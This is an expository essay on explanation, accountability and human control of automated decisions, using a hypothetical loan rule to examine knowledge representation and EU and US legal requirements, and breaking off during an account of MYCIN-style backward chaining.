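# Explainability, accountability and human control of autonomous AI systems, and their dependence on knowledge representation

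## Three demands on autonomous systems and the case for explicit knowledge

An autonomous decision system makes or carries out decisions without a person settling each case. Examples include programs that approve or refuse credit, choose a medical treatment, steer a car or pick a target for a weapon. The people affected by these decisions, and regulators, make three demands: an explanation of the decision, somebody accountable for it, and continued human control of the system. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued that a system can meet these demands only if its knowledge is represented in explicit, readable symbols that it uses to make decisions. Others think that different tools are enough, such as statistical probes of a model from outside, good logs, an off switch, or the model's own account of its reasoning.

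Suppose a lender's only rule is to grant a loan if the applicant has an income of at least 30,000 and has not defaulted (failed to repay a debt as agreed) in the past 24 months. The system refuses an applicant who earns 28,000 and has no default, and the applicant wants to know why. A black-box model, whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal computation they cannot follow, could have produced the same refusal, and the letter to the applicant might look identical.

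### Explanation, accountability, control

An explanation answers the question of why a system decided as it did, and what a good answer contains depends on who it is for and why they need it. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that recommends a non-standard treatment. The physician wants to know which feature of the patient led to the recommendation and how the recommendation fits with known biology. The patient needs more basic information about the condition, and a hospital administrator may want to hear about possible bias. In the loan case, the applicant wants to know what to dispute or change, while a regulator wants to know whether the lender treats everyone at 28,000 alike.

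Transparency is a looser term. Chari and colleagues use it for general information about a system's operation, capabilities, training data and fairness. A lender could publish all of that and still leave the applicant to work out which part bore on one refusal. Usage varies, though. In *AI RMF 1.0*, the 2023 risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". In those terms, the applicant wants interpretability. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) says more bluntly that AI has not converged on definitions of explanation and justification.

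Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to answer for a decision and bear the consequences. NIST treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, which seems right because nobody can properly answer for a decision without a record of how it was made. But even a fully transparent system can leave open who compensates the applicant. Explanation might even reduce accountability. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that people who ask for an explanation expect reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons starts to seem like an appropriate target of blame. The paper cites evidence that people blame AI systems that make bail decisions much as they blame human judges. If this carries over to lending, a fluent refusal letter could lead the applicant to blame "the algorithm" rather than the credit committee that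 chose 30,000. This shift in perception would not relieve the committee of responsibility, but it means that a lender can improve its explanations and still become less accountable in practice.

People have control over a system when they can direct it, intervene in its operation and stop it. NIST counts the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a misbehaving system among the practical approaches to safety. The stricter philosophical notion of meaningful human control requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and its outcomes to be traceable to a responsible person. Either control or transparency can exist without the other. A loan officer may see every calculation but lack the authority to overturn the result, and another may be able to switch off a model that nobody understands.

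Accuracy is a separate matter. NIST, following an international standard, defines it as closeness to the true values or to values accepted as true. For the lender, this means correctly predicting whether the applicant would have repaid. The 30,000 rule takes one line to state but may predict repayment poorly. A black-box model may do better without giving the applicant any reasoning to challenge. NIST notes that transparency doesn't guarantee accuracy, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate.

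### Causes and reasons

The question "Why did the system refuse?" can be answered with a cause or a reason. The cause is that the program compared 28,000 with 30,000, the comparison came out false, and the program took the branch that prints a refusal. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, in this case that the lender requires an income of at least 30,000 and the applicant earns less.

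Philosophers of action draw finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which the agent acts, and explanatory reasons, which explain the action but need not favour it or motivate the agent. When Othello kills Desdemona, nothing favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains what he does. Similarly, suppose a loan applicant earns 82,000 but a clerk enters 28,000. The figure in the database completely explains the refusal, although no reason favours it.

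The encyclopedia's other example matters more for machines. A government taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity is a good reason for the tax, and the tax will help to do that, but the government acts because several ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks. Similarly, a lender's model might refuse the applicant because of her postcode while the letter cites her income. Income may be a good reason to refuse her, but it isn't the reason the system did, so an applicant who relied on the letter and raised her income to 30,000 could be refused again.

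Reasons, unlike bare causes, are also general. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who holds that a reason is typically a rule or principle "broader than the decision itself". By citing the threshold, the lender commits itself to how it will treat the next applicant who earns 28,000, and this one if she returns earning 30,000. Writing "your score was 0.41" would commit it to much less.

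The word "justification" can cause confusion. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) notes that AI researchers commonly use it for an account of the rationale behind each inference step, whereas in ethics a justification gives reasons why it is good that something happened. A program can justify the refusal in the first sense without explaining why an income under 30,000 should count against anyone. The reason, if there is one, probably lies in the lender's past losses, which the rule does not include.

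*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) questions whether a program can have a reason at all, since an AI system presumably lacks mental states. It adds a prior difficulty, that we need to know what a system's output means before we can ask for the reason behind it. If the loan program returns 0, somebody must have settled whether 0 means "refuse", "high risk" or "form incomplete". A person's motivating reason is a matter of psychology, which a loan program lacks, so anyone who speaks of the program's actual reason needs a substitute. The usual substitute is causal, and treats the actual reason as whichever consideration inside the system produced the output. Knowledge representation is relevant to identifying that consideration.

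### Writing knowledge down

Knowledge representation is the writing down of facts, concepts and rules in symbols that people can read and a program reasons with. For the loan, the facts are that the applicant's income is 28,000 and that the database lists no default. The rule, in a semi-formal notation where the arrow means "if", is:

grant(x) ← income(x) ≥ 30,000 and no default(x, past 24 months)

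An inference engine is a general procedure that combines facts with rules to reach conclusions. It can start from the facts and look for rules whose conditions they satisfy, or start from the question, such as whether to grant a loan, and work back to the conditions it has to check. The facts and rules are stored separately, in a knowledge base. Because the engine contains nothing about loans, the lender can raise the threshold to 32,000 by editing one line of the knowledge base. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, including the medical program MYCIN, had this two-part structure.

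Even this toy rule depends on unstated assumptions. It gives a condition for granting a loan, but failing to meet it does not strictly imply refusal, since there might be another way to qualify. To refuse, the system must also assume that the rule covers every route to a loan. The default condition needs a similar assumption, because a database lists only the defaults that happened. An overview titled *Knowledge Representation* describes this as a "closed world" assumption, meaning that the representation contains all facts of a certain kind, so the program may take a missing one to be false. If a credit bureau reports a default a month late, the engine will wrongly conclude in the meantime that there was none.

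The vocabulary also needs definitions that specify, for example, whether "income" includes a housing benefit and whether a phone bill paid two weeks late is a default. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the concepts in a domain, with axioms that say how they relate, for instance that every salary is income and that no borrowed sum is. Part of the motive for ontologies is practical. *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing* describes the problem of knowledge bases that use different names for the same relation, and proposes shared sets of explicitly defined terms to remove such arbitrary differences. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between things, for example that the applicant works for a bakery, that the bakery pays a salary, and that the salary is 28,000. An ontology often supplies the types of the things and the links.

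### Smith's hypothesis

The tradition's founding assumption has its standard wording from Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, a report on a programming language that could reason about its own operations. Smith called the assumption the knowledge representation hypothesis. It concerns any mechanical process that behaves intelligently, and it sets two conditions on some of the parts of that process:

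- outside observers naturally take these parts to state, in propositions, the knowledge that the process exhibits;
- whatever observers read into them, the same parts "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour.

"Formal" here means that the process reacts only to the shape of the symbols. *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (Rapaport, 2004) lists this as a separate part of Smith's fuller statement. For example, an engine does not need to understand what money is to compare 28,000 with 30,000.

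A system can meet one of Smith's two conditions without meeting the other, as three hypothetical lenders show. Only Alder meets both, because it decides who gets a loan by running a written rule that people can read. Birch posts the same rule on its website but decides with a black-box model, so deleting the rule would not change any decision. Cedar posts nothing and uses a trained network, whose numerical weights cause each decision but which nobody can read as statements about income.

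Smith did not endorse the hypothesis. He distinguished a strong version, that knowing requires representations, from a weaker one, that it is possible to build a system that knows by using them. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one too. Learned systems without hand-written knowledge now do much that his contemporaries would have called intelligent, which counts against the strong version unless someone finds representations inside them. This does not refute the claim about explanation, because a system might decide very well without explicit knowledge and still need it to give its reasons.

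But Smith also found from his own programming that writing a program does not force anyone to make their ideas explicit, and that the principles that hold a program together often appear nowhere in its code. The loan rule, for example, contains the number 30,000 but not the reason for choosing it.

### What a representation does

Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What Is a Knowledge Representation?*, described knowledge representations by how they are used. They listed five roles that a representation plays and warned that these roles place different and sometimes conflicting demands on it.

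1. It is a surrogate, a stand-in for things in the world, so that a program can work out consequences by reasoning instead of acting. The figure 28,000 stands in for a year of somebody's wages.
2. It is a set of ontological commitments, an answer to the question in what terms to think about the world. The lender's rule has terms for income and default and none for savings or rent.
3. It is a fragmentary theory of intelligent reasoning, which covers both the inferences that the representation permits and the narrower set that it recommends. From "the income is 28,000" logic permits the conclusion "the income is 28,000 and the income is 28,000", and no sensible program would bother.
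4. It is a medium for efficient computation, because a program has to finish its reasoning in reasonable time.
5. It is a medium of human expression, a language in which people tell the machine, and one another, about the world.

The fifth role is the most obviously relevant to explanation. Davis and colleagues offer a practical test for it: how easily can people say and think things in the language? What is possible only in principle may be useless to them. A rule base with ten thousand interacting rules can technically meet Smith's conditions and still be too complex for any loan officer to understand.

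In its first role, as a surrogate, a representation never matches its original perfectly, so a program that reasons long and broadly enough about the natural world will reach false conclusions even if its inferences are sound. Explicit knowledge lets people find such errors but does not guarantee their absence. For example, an applicant whose wages rose last month will get a refusal that is clear and traceable but mistaken.

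### The dependence argument

With these pieces in place, the case for explicit knowledge runs as follows.

1. A decision that a person may contest needs a reason: a general consideration, together with the facts that bring the case under it.
2. A system can report its actual reason only if that reason exists in the system as an identifiable structure that operates in producing the decision.
3. Such a structure is a knowledge representation.

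Conclusion: a system can support contestable decisions only if it contains a knowledge representation that takes part in them.

The argument has a gap because premise 1 requires only some reason for the decision, while premise 2 is about the actual reason. Birch could have an employee review the file afresh and write a sound case for refusal, whatever the model's output was based on. To close the gap, a defender has to strengthen premise 1 to the claim that a person contesting a decision needs the reason on which the system acted. The postcode example is the best argument for this change. It has less force when the employee decides the case again and has the power to grant the loan, because the system's reason then hardly matters.

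A second doubt about Premise 1 is that people also contest decisions on grounds other than the reasons for them. The applicant whose income the clerk mistyped needs to see the figure and get it corrected, which she can do without knowing the threshold. But she has to know that income mattered. If the model used two hundred inputs and the lender gives no reason, she does not know which to check.

Premise 2 looks strongest when we compare Alder with Birch, and weakest when we experiment on Cedar. Suppose an outsider resubmits an application to Cedar's network with the income changed to 30,000, and the network grants the loan. This is decent evidence that income made the difference, and nobody had to find a rule inside the network to get it. But the two answers are consistent with a threshold of 30,000, a threshold of 29,000, or one that varies with the applicant's age. More queries would narrow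 the options, but with many inputs they will not cover them all. A defender of premise 2 will say that the outsider has found a pattern in the system's behaviour but not what produces it. A critic can reply that the pattern is enough for an applicant who plans to reapply with an income of 30,000.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on how broadly one reads "knowledge representation". *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* adopts Allen Newell's 1982 idea of the knowledge level, at which observers attribute knowledge to an agent from its actions, independently of the symbols it uses internally. On this view, if Cedar's network decided every case exactly as the loan rule does, it would know the rule, even if nobody could find the rule inside it. Suppose researchers did find a pattern of activity in the network that tracked "income below 30,000" and caused the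 refusals. That pattern would be an identifiable, operative structure, as premise 2 requires. Whether it would also be a representation in Smith's sense depends on whether observers who need special instruments to read it still "naturally" take it as a statement. If such a pattern counts, premise 3 holds but no longer favours hand-written symbols. If only written symbols count, premise 3 may well be false. This disagreement is old; Kirsh, in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, included the assumption that propositional terms describe cognition well among the field's five foundational issues.

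The argument for explicit knowledge concerns explanation, and it applies less to accountability and control than its advocates sometimes suggest. To hold someone accountable for the refusal, an investigator must establish who set the threshold, who entered the income figure and which version of the program ran. A record of these facts need not include the reason for the decision, though it helps to know whether the fault lay in the rule or in the data. Similarly, only some kinds of control depend on explicit knowledge. A manager at Alder can change future decisions by editing the rule and can foresee the effect on a given applicant, but a manager at Cedar doesn't need an explicit rule to switch the network off.

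Each mechanism on offer for meeting the three demands strains the argument at a different point. Premise 2 takes most of the pressure.

| Mechanism | What it could give the refused applicant | Where the pressure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of rules in expert systems | The rule and the facts that led to the refusal | Premise 1: a rule on its own may be too thin a reason, because the case for the rule is missing |
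| Ontologies and knowledge graphs | A definition of "income" and the linked facts behind the figure | Premise 2: readable facts may sit beside a decision without operating in it |
| Provenance records and audit trails | The source of the income figure and the version of the program that ran | Premise 1: people can contest a wrong input or a faulty process without a reason |
| Post-hoc explainers such as LIME and SHAP | A score for how much each input contributed | Premise 2: the explainer offers an account where nobody has identified an operative reason |
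| Logical analysis of learned models | A smallest set of input values that guarantees refusal | Premise 2: the guarantee can hold of a model that contains no written rule |
| Language models' stated reasoning, and readings of their internals | A fluent paragraph, or a located pattern of activity | Premise 2 for the paragraph, which may have played no part in the decision; premise 3 for the pattern, which nobody wrote |
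| Explicit goals and rules for control | A threshold that a responsible person can inspect and change | The extension to control: a stop switch works without any represented reason |

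## What laws and standards require, sector by sector

Whether a contestable decision needs a reason is partly a legal question, and the answer differs for loans, cars, weapons, medical devices and aircraft. Premise 1 of the dependence argument matters in practice largely because firms that must give reasons by law need a source for them. Some current rules require reasons, though usually less detailed ones than the premise describes. Many require test results or a log, which a system can supply without containing any readable rules.

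### The ten-euro phone contract

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In most cases where it permits such decisions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", though lawyers disagreed for years about how much information that was.

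The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, reports that an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of her credit standing. The operator relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But the customer's credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, so she could not have learned from it why she was refused.

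An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information about the logic nor an adequate explanation of why it could not provide it. The decision was final, and the Vienna city authorities had to enforce it, as Antunes (2025) recounts in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*. The court dealing with enforcement then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

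The Court held that the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Working out such changes for a complex model is a separate technical problem, but it is trivial for the loan rule, under which the applicant would have got the loan at 30,000.

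The agency could not refuse access simply by claiming trade secrecy. A firm that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. A lender can therefore still keep its formula from the applicant in some cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled that national laws cannot exclude access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

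Because of the word "actually", Birch, the lender that posts a readable rule but decides with a black-box model, would fail the test if it sent its applicant the posted rule. Alder would pass because it decides by the rule. The Court's objection to bare algorithms would not apply to Alder, since anyone can follow a one-line rule. It would apply to a lender that sent out a complete list of two hundred numerical weights, which would be accurate but useless to the applicant.

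Cedar is the difficult case because it uses a trained network with no written rule. If "principles" means general rules that operate inside the system, Cedar may have none to describe, and the judgment supports premise 2. On a weaker reading, Cedar must tell the applicant which data the network used and how changes in those data affect the result, both of which it could establish by experiment. The weaker reading seems more likely to be right, because the Court defined its requirement by what the customer must come to understand, and its example of a helpful explanation concerns how the output varies with the input.

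### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), an anti-discrimination law, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that denies credit must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or her failure to reach a qualifying score. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade body America's Credit Unions, quotes this restriction.

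In *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection to creditworthiness the applicant cannot see, such as "age of automobile". But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The official commentary also discourages listing more than four reasons, since a longer list is unlikely to help.

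The American notice can contain much less than a general rule and the facts that fall under it. "Income" might be enough for the refused applicant, without the threshold of 30,000. She would know what to check for a clerk's error but not how much more she needed to earn. The law is stricter about faithfulness than about content, because the notice must name the factors that actually counted. It would also not allow an employee to write a new justification for a refusal that a model had already decided. The reasons must come from the scoring if the applicant failed at that stage, and from the employee's review if she passed the scoring and an employee then refused her.

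Even a simple scoring system leaves room for choice about which factors count as the principal ones. The commentary accepts two methods, and others that give substantially similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 75 and she gets 65:

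| | Income | Credit history | Time at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 31 | 36 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 45 | 11 |

By the first method her main problem is income, where she is 11 points short, and by the second it is credit history, where she is 10 points short. Although everything in the scorecard is visible and every number is correct, "the actual reason" for a refusal can still depend on whom one compares her with, so an explicit representation may not settle the matter.

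The CFPB's position on black-box models has become less clear. In 2022 it issued a circular stating that lenders may not use technology that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of its sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It cited a policy of issuing guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduces compliance burdens, and did not specifically dispute the reasoning about algorithms. It also said the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

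Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in the mortgage trade press, reports that a "Circular 2026-03" restored the same position in May 2026. Liput may have confused this with Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and content, so it would be unwise to rely on the report. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars, because the statute, the regulation and the commentary still require it, and none of them makes an exception for lenders that do not understand their own models.

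### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places most of its duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that qualify as high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI that performs a safety function in products they cover can also qualify. Four of the Act's articles concern explanation, accountability and control.

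- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. For most systems the article does not prescribe the contents of each entry, and it does not ask for the reason behind an output.
- **Article 13** concerns information for the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output.
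- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Whether human overseers do these things well is a question for experiments.
- **Article 86** is the only one of the four addressed to the affected person. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system may obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

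Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. The GDPR largely provides that right for fully automated loan refusals. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer approves a model's recommendation, because the officer's approval may take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Alder, the lender with the most readable system, may not have to comply with the AI Act's duties. A recital indicates that the Act's definition of AI should not cover systems that automatically execute rules defined solely by people, and Alder's one-line program is probably such a system. The Act can still cover more elaborate symbolic systems, and a 2026 amendment includes a code for expert and knowledge-based systems in its list for accrediting assessment bodies. A lender might therefore avoid the Act's duties by deciding in the simplest and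 most transparent way, but the GDPR would still apply.

That amendment also changed the timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The legislators said they delayed these sections because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

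Article 86 was not postponed. It belongs to a different chapter, so it follows the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. A person's right to an explanation has therefore started more than a year before the duty to build systems that can log events or help a deployer interpret their output. The deployer's duty to tell her that a high-risk system was involved is also postponed, so she may not know that she has anything to ask about.

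The Article 86 right to an explanation may have little practical effect before December 2027. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service when Chapter III begins to apply, unless the design changes significantly from then on. Because the exemption is from "this Regulation" and deployers count as operators, a literal reading would release a lender from Article 86 for as long as it kept its old model. A court might read the provision more narrowly, since the accompanying recital covers certification and other burdens on providers but does not mention the rights of affected people. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

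### Vehicles, weapons, medical devices and aircraft

After a crash, an urgent question is often who or what was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which governs the approval of cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, therefore requires a data storage system for automated driving. The system logs when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time and, where appropriate, a "reason for the occurrence".

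That last item is a cause, in the sense used earlier. It might show that the automation switched off because the driver pressed the brake, but not why the software mistook a lorry's white side for open sky. Investigators can use the log to decide whether to look first at the driver or the manufacturer, which is a large part of accountability, but the log does not explain the system's perception and planning. The United States also collects evidence after the event, under a standing order from its road safety agency that has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

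The rules on weapons are mainly about human authority. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgement by choosing the weapon and the area and time of its use, without approving every shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, senior review of certain weapons before development and fielding, and interfaces that trained operators readily understand. Internationally, guiding principles endorsed by states in 2019 hold that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not binding, and they do not specify what the responsible human has to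 know.

Medical device rules mainly require evidence that the product works. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evaluation and, for software, verification, validation and risk management across its life cycle. A program that finds tumours in scans can meet these requirements without explaining why it marked a particular shadow. Devices that need outside assessment will also come under Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act from August 2028. The amended Act allows the European Commission to limit those duties where the medical rules already give equivalent protection.

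Of the rules discussed here, the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act comes closest to rewarding developers for explaining their software's recommendations. Under the Act, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images and that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software. The developer of a suitable product can therefore either show a regulator that it performs well or show doctors enough of the grounds for each recommendation to judge it themselves.

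Aviation relies on demanding tests and good records. European certification standards for large aeroplanes require that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, which the accompanying guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours, and that no single failure can cause one. Flight recorders preserve what happened. EU law on accident investigation confines investigators to preventing future accidents, without apportioning blame or liability. Aviation has perhaps the best audit trail of any sector, but it deliberately keeps its main use of that trail separate from holding anyone to account.

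The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly. Under the Act, those requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The articles on logs, information and oversight will therefore affect pilots and manufacturers only in whatever form the Commission writes them into those rules.

### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

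Most of these texts require "appropriate" or "meaningful" information without giving a scale for measuring it. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2021 by the engineering association IEEE, is an attempt to supply one. It grades an autonomous system's transparency from 0 to 5. The grading is separate for each of several groups, such as users, accident investigators and safety certifiers, so a system can score well for one group and badly for another.

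For users, the levels run roughly as follows.

1. The user gets accessible documentation of how the system behaves and the principles on which it works.
2. She also gets interactive training material, in which she can rehearse dealing with the system.
3. She can ask the system for a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done.
4. She can ask what it would do in a situation that she describes.
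5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to her needs and circumstances.

Level 0 means no transparency. For a loan program, level 4 may be easier to meet than level 3. Cedar can answer "What would you do if I earned 30,000?" by running its network on the altered application. To answer "Why did you refuse me?" it needs either an operative reason or a method for estimating one. The standard does not require a particular technology for either answer.

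The levels for accident investigators rise with how much of an incident they can reconstruct from the system's own data, from basic evidence of what happened towards a fuller account of the decisions and what led to them. A user beside a robot that is behaving unexpectedly needs a short answer immediately, whereas an investigator can spend months with a large log. In its guidance on machine learning, the European aviation safety agency similarly distinguishes explanations for people operating a system from explanations for developers and investigators.

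Under IEEE 7001, a buyer can specify "level 3 for users" and an assessor can check whether a system meets it. The standard does not set the level that a loan program or a car should reach. It also does not require a level 3 explanation to be good enough for the recipient to contest a decision.

### What would satisfy each rule

The table groups the requirements by the kind of evidence that would meet them. The last column covers black-box models because the dependence argument implies that they should fail wherever the law requires a reason.

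| What would satisfy it | Requirement | Could a black-box model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | EU medical device rules on clinical evaluation and software validation | Yes, if it performs well enough |
| Test results | Aviation limits on catastrophic failure | In principle, though proving so low a failure rate for a learned model is very hard |
| Test results, with instructions | AI Act, Article 13 | Probably, if the deployer can still interpret the output |
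| A log | AI Act, Article 12 | Yes |
| A log | UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping | Yes |
| A log | IEEE 7001, for accident investigators | Yes at the lower levels |
| A reason | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after C-203/22 | Perhaps, if experiments on the model count as showing how it used the data |
| A reason | Regulation B notice of credit refusal | Only if the lender can identify the principal factors accurately |
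| A reason | AI Act, Article 86 | Perhaps; no court has settled what the "main elements" of a decision are |
| A reason | US exemption for software that advises doctors | Hardly, if the doctor cannot review the basis of the advice |
| Power to intervene, with testing and training | AI Act, Article 14; Directive 3000.09 | Yes for stopping it; less clearly for judging when to |

The rules that require a reason mostly cover decisions about one identifiable person who may want to dispute them, and advice that a professional has to act on. This gives some support to Premise 1, which is about such decisions. But none of the rules requires hand-written symbols, and even the strictest, the American credit notice, requires only the factors, not the rule that connects them to the outcome.

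### Would testing outcomes serve people better?

Some critics think that the requirements to give reasons are a mistake. They argue that applicants mainly want a lender to judge people accurately and treat groups fairly, and that statistics show this far better than refusal letters do. A lender could truthfully cite low income in every refusal and still refuse one ethnic group far more often than others with the same repayment record. A regulator with ten thousand decisions could quickly find that pattern, which nobody could see from a single letter. The philosopher Alex John London made a related case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and he argued that careful evidence of a diagnostic system's accuracy and reliability should matter more than an explanation of its inner workings.

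This argument is persuasive for drugs and scans, where doctors can often find out later who was ill. Lending decisions are harder to test because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a model wrongly rejects everyone from one postcode, the lender makes no loans there and so gets no direct evidence of the mistake.

Good average results also don't show an individual what to contest. If a model decides 98% of 10,000 applications correctly, 200 people get the wrong decision, and none of them can tell from the test that they are among the 200. The test doesn't help anyone find a clerk's typing error, which can cause a wrong refusal however good the model is.

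Outcome testing needs legal backing as well as data, and it recently lost some of that backing in American credit law. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from the GAO, Congress's audit office. Unequal refusal rates may still help to prove intentional discrimination, and other laws may apply to them. But critics who want outcome tests to replace reasons for credit decisions under ECOA now have to explain who would enforce the results.

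The objection does show that explanations are not enough. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender discriminates should ask for its refusal rates before reading the letters that explain the refusals.

### Are human deciders any more transparent?

The second objection is that people are black boxes too. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned position. A loan officer who writes "insufficient income" may be equally mistaken about her own reasons. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of algorithms often demand more transparency from machines than anyone expects of people, and that the explanations people give one another, in terms of aims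 and considerations, should be enough for machines too.

American credit law is less open than one might expect to the charge of holding machines to a higher standard than people, because it makes the same formal demand of both. When a person decides, the CFPB requires reasons that relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. However, a scoring system's reasons are easier to check. An investigator can rerun the system with one figure changed, but cannot have a loan officer make the original decision again under the same conditions with a different file. It is therefore reasonable to ask more of the scoring system.

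Scale is another reason to treat loan officers and models differently. An officer's unnoticed bias against a postcode affects only the files she handles, while the same bias in a widely used model affects every applicant the model assesses, perhaps at several lenders at once. A manager can also question, retrain or dismiss the officer. A model can be retrained, but it cannot account for its decisions, so the people responsible for it need another way to find out what went wrong.

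Still, the comparison with people weakens the dependence argument. People contest human officials' decisions all the time without any access to the brain structures that produced them. This is tolerable because a second person can look at the file, hear the applicant and decide again. If that appeal is enough when a human made the first decision, a defender of premise 2 has to show why it would not be enough when Cedar's network refuses an application. The best available answer is that, in practice, the applicant needs to know which facts to bring evidence about.

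## How rule-based systems answer "why" and "how"

A program that decides by written rules can record the rules it tried and the facts it used, so Alder's program can print the facts that counted against an applicant. Researchers used such records to build explanations for the expert systems of the 1970s. Some of these researchers soon concluded that an accurate record often fails to explain a decision.

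### Working back from a question

MYCIN, the best known of these systems, worked back from a question to the facts it needed, which is called backward chaining. Suppose Alder divides its loan rule into two:

- Rule 1: grant(x) ← adequate income(x) and no default(x, past 24 months)
- Rule 2: adequate income(x) ← income(x) ≥ 30,000

The engine starts with the goal of deciding whether to grant the loan. It searches for rules that conclude "grant" and finds rule 1. The first condition of rule 1 becomes a new goal, and the engine finds that rule 2 could establish it. Rule 2 depends on the applicant's income. No rule can derive that figure, so the program asks the clerk, who types 28,000. Rule 2 fails, and so does rule 1. No other rule can grant a loan, so under the closed-world assumption the program refuses it.

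The goals and rules form a tree:

- Goal: grant the loan?
  - Rule 1 (failed at its first condition)
    - Goal: adequate income?
      - Rule 2 (failed)
        - Goal: income? (the clerk entered 28,000)
    - Goal: no default in the past 24 months? (never checked)

### Up the tree for WHY, down for HOW

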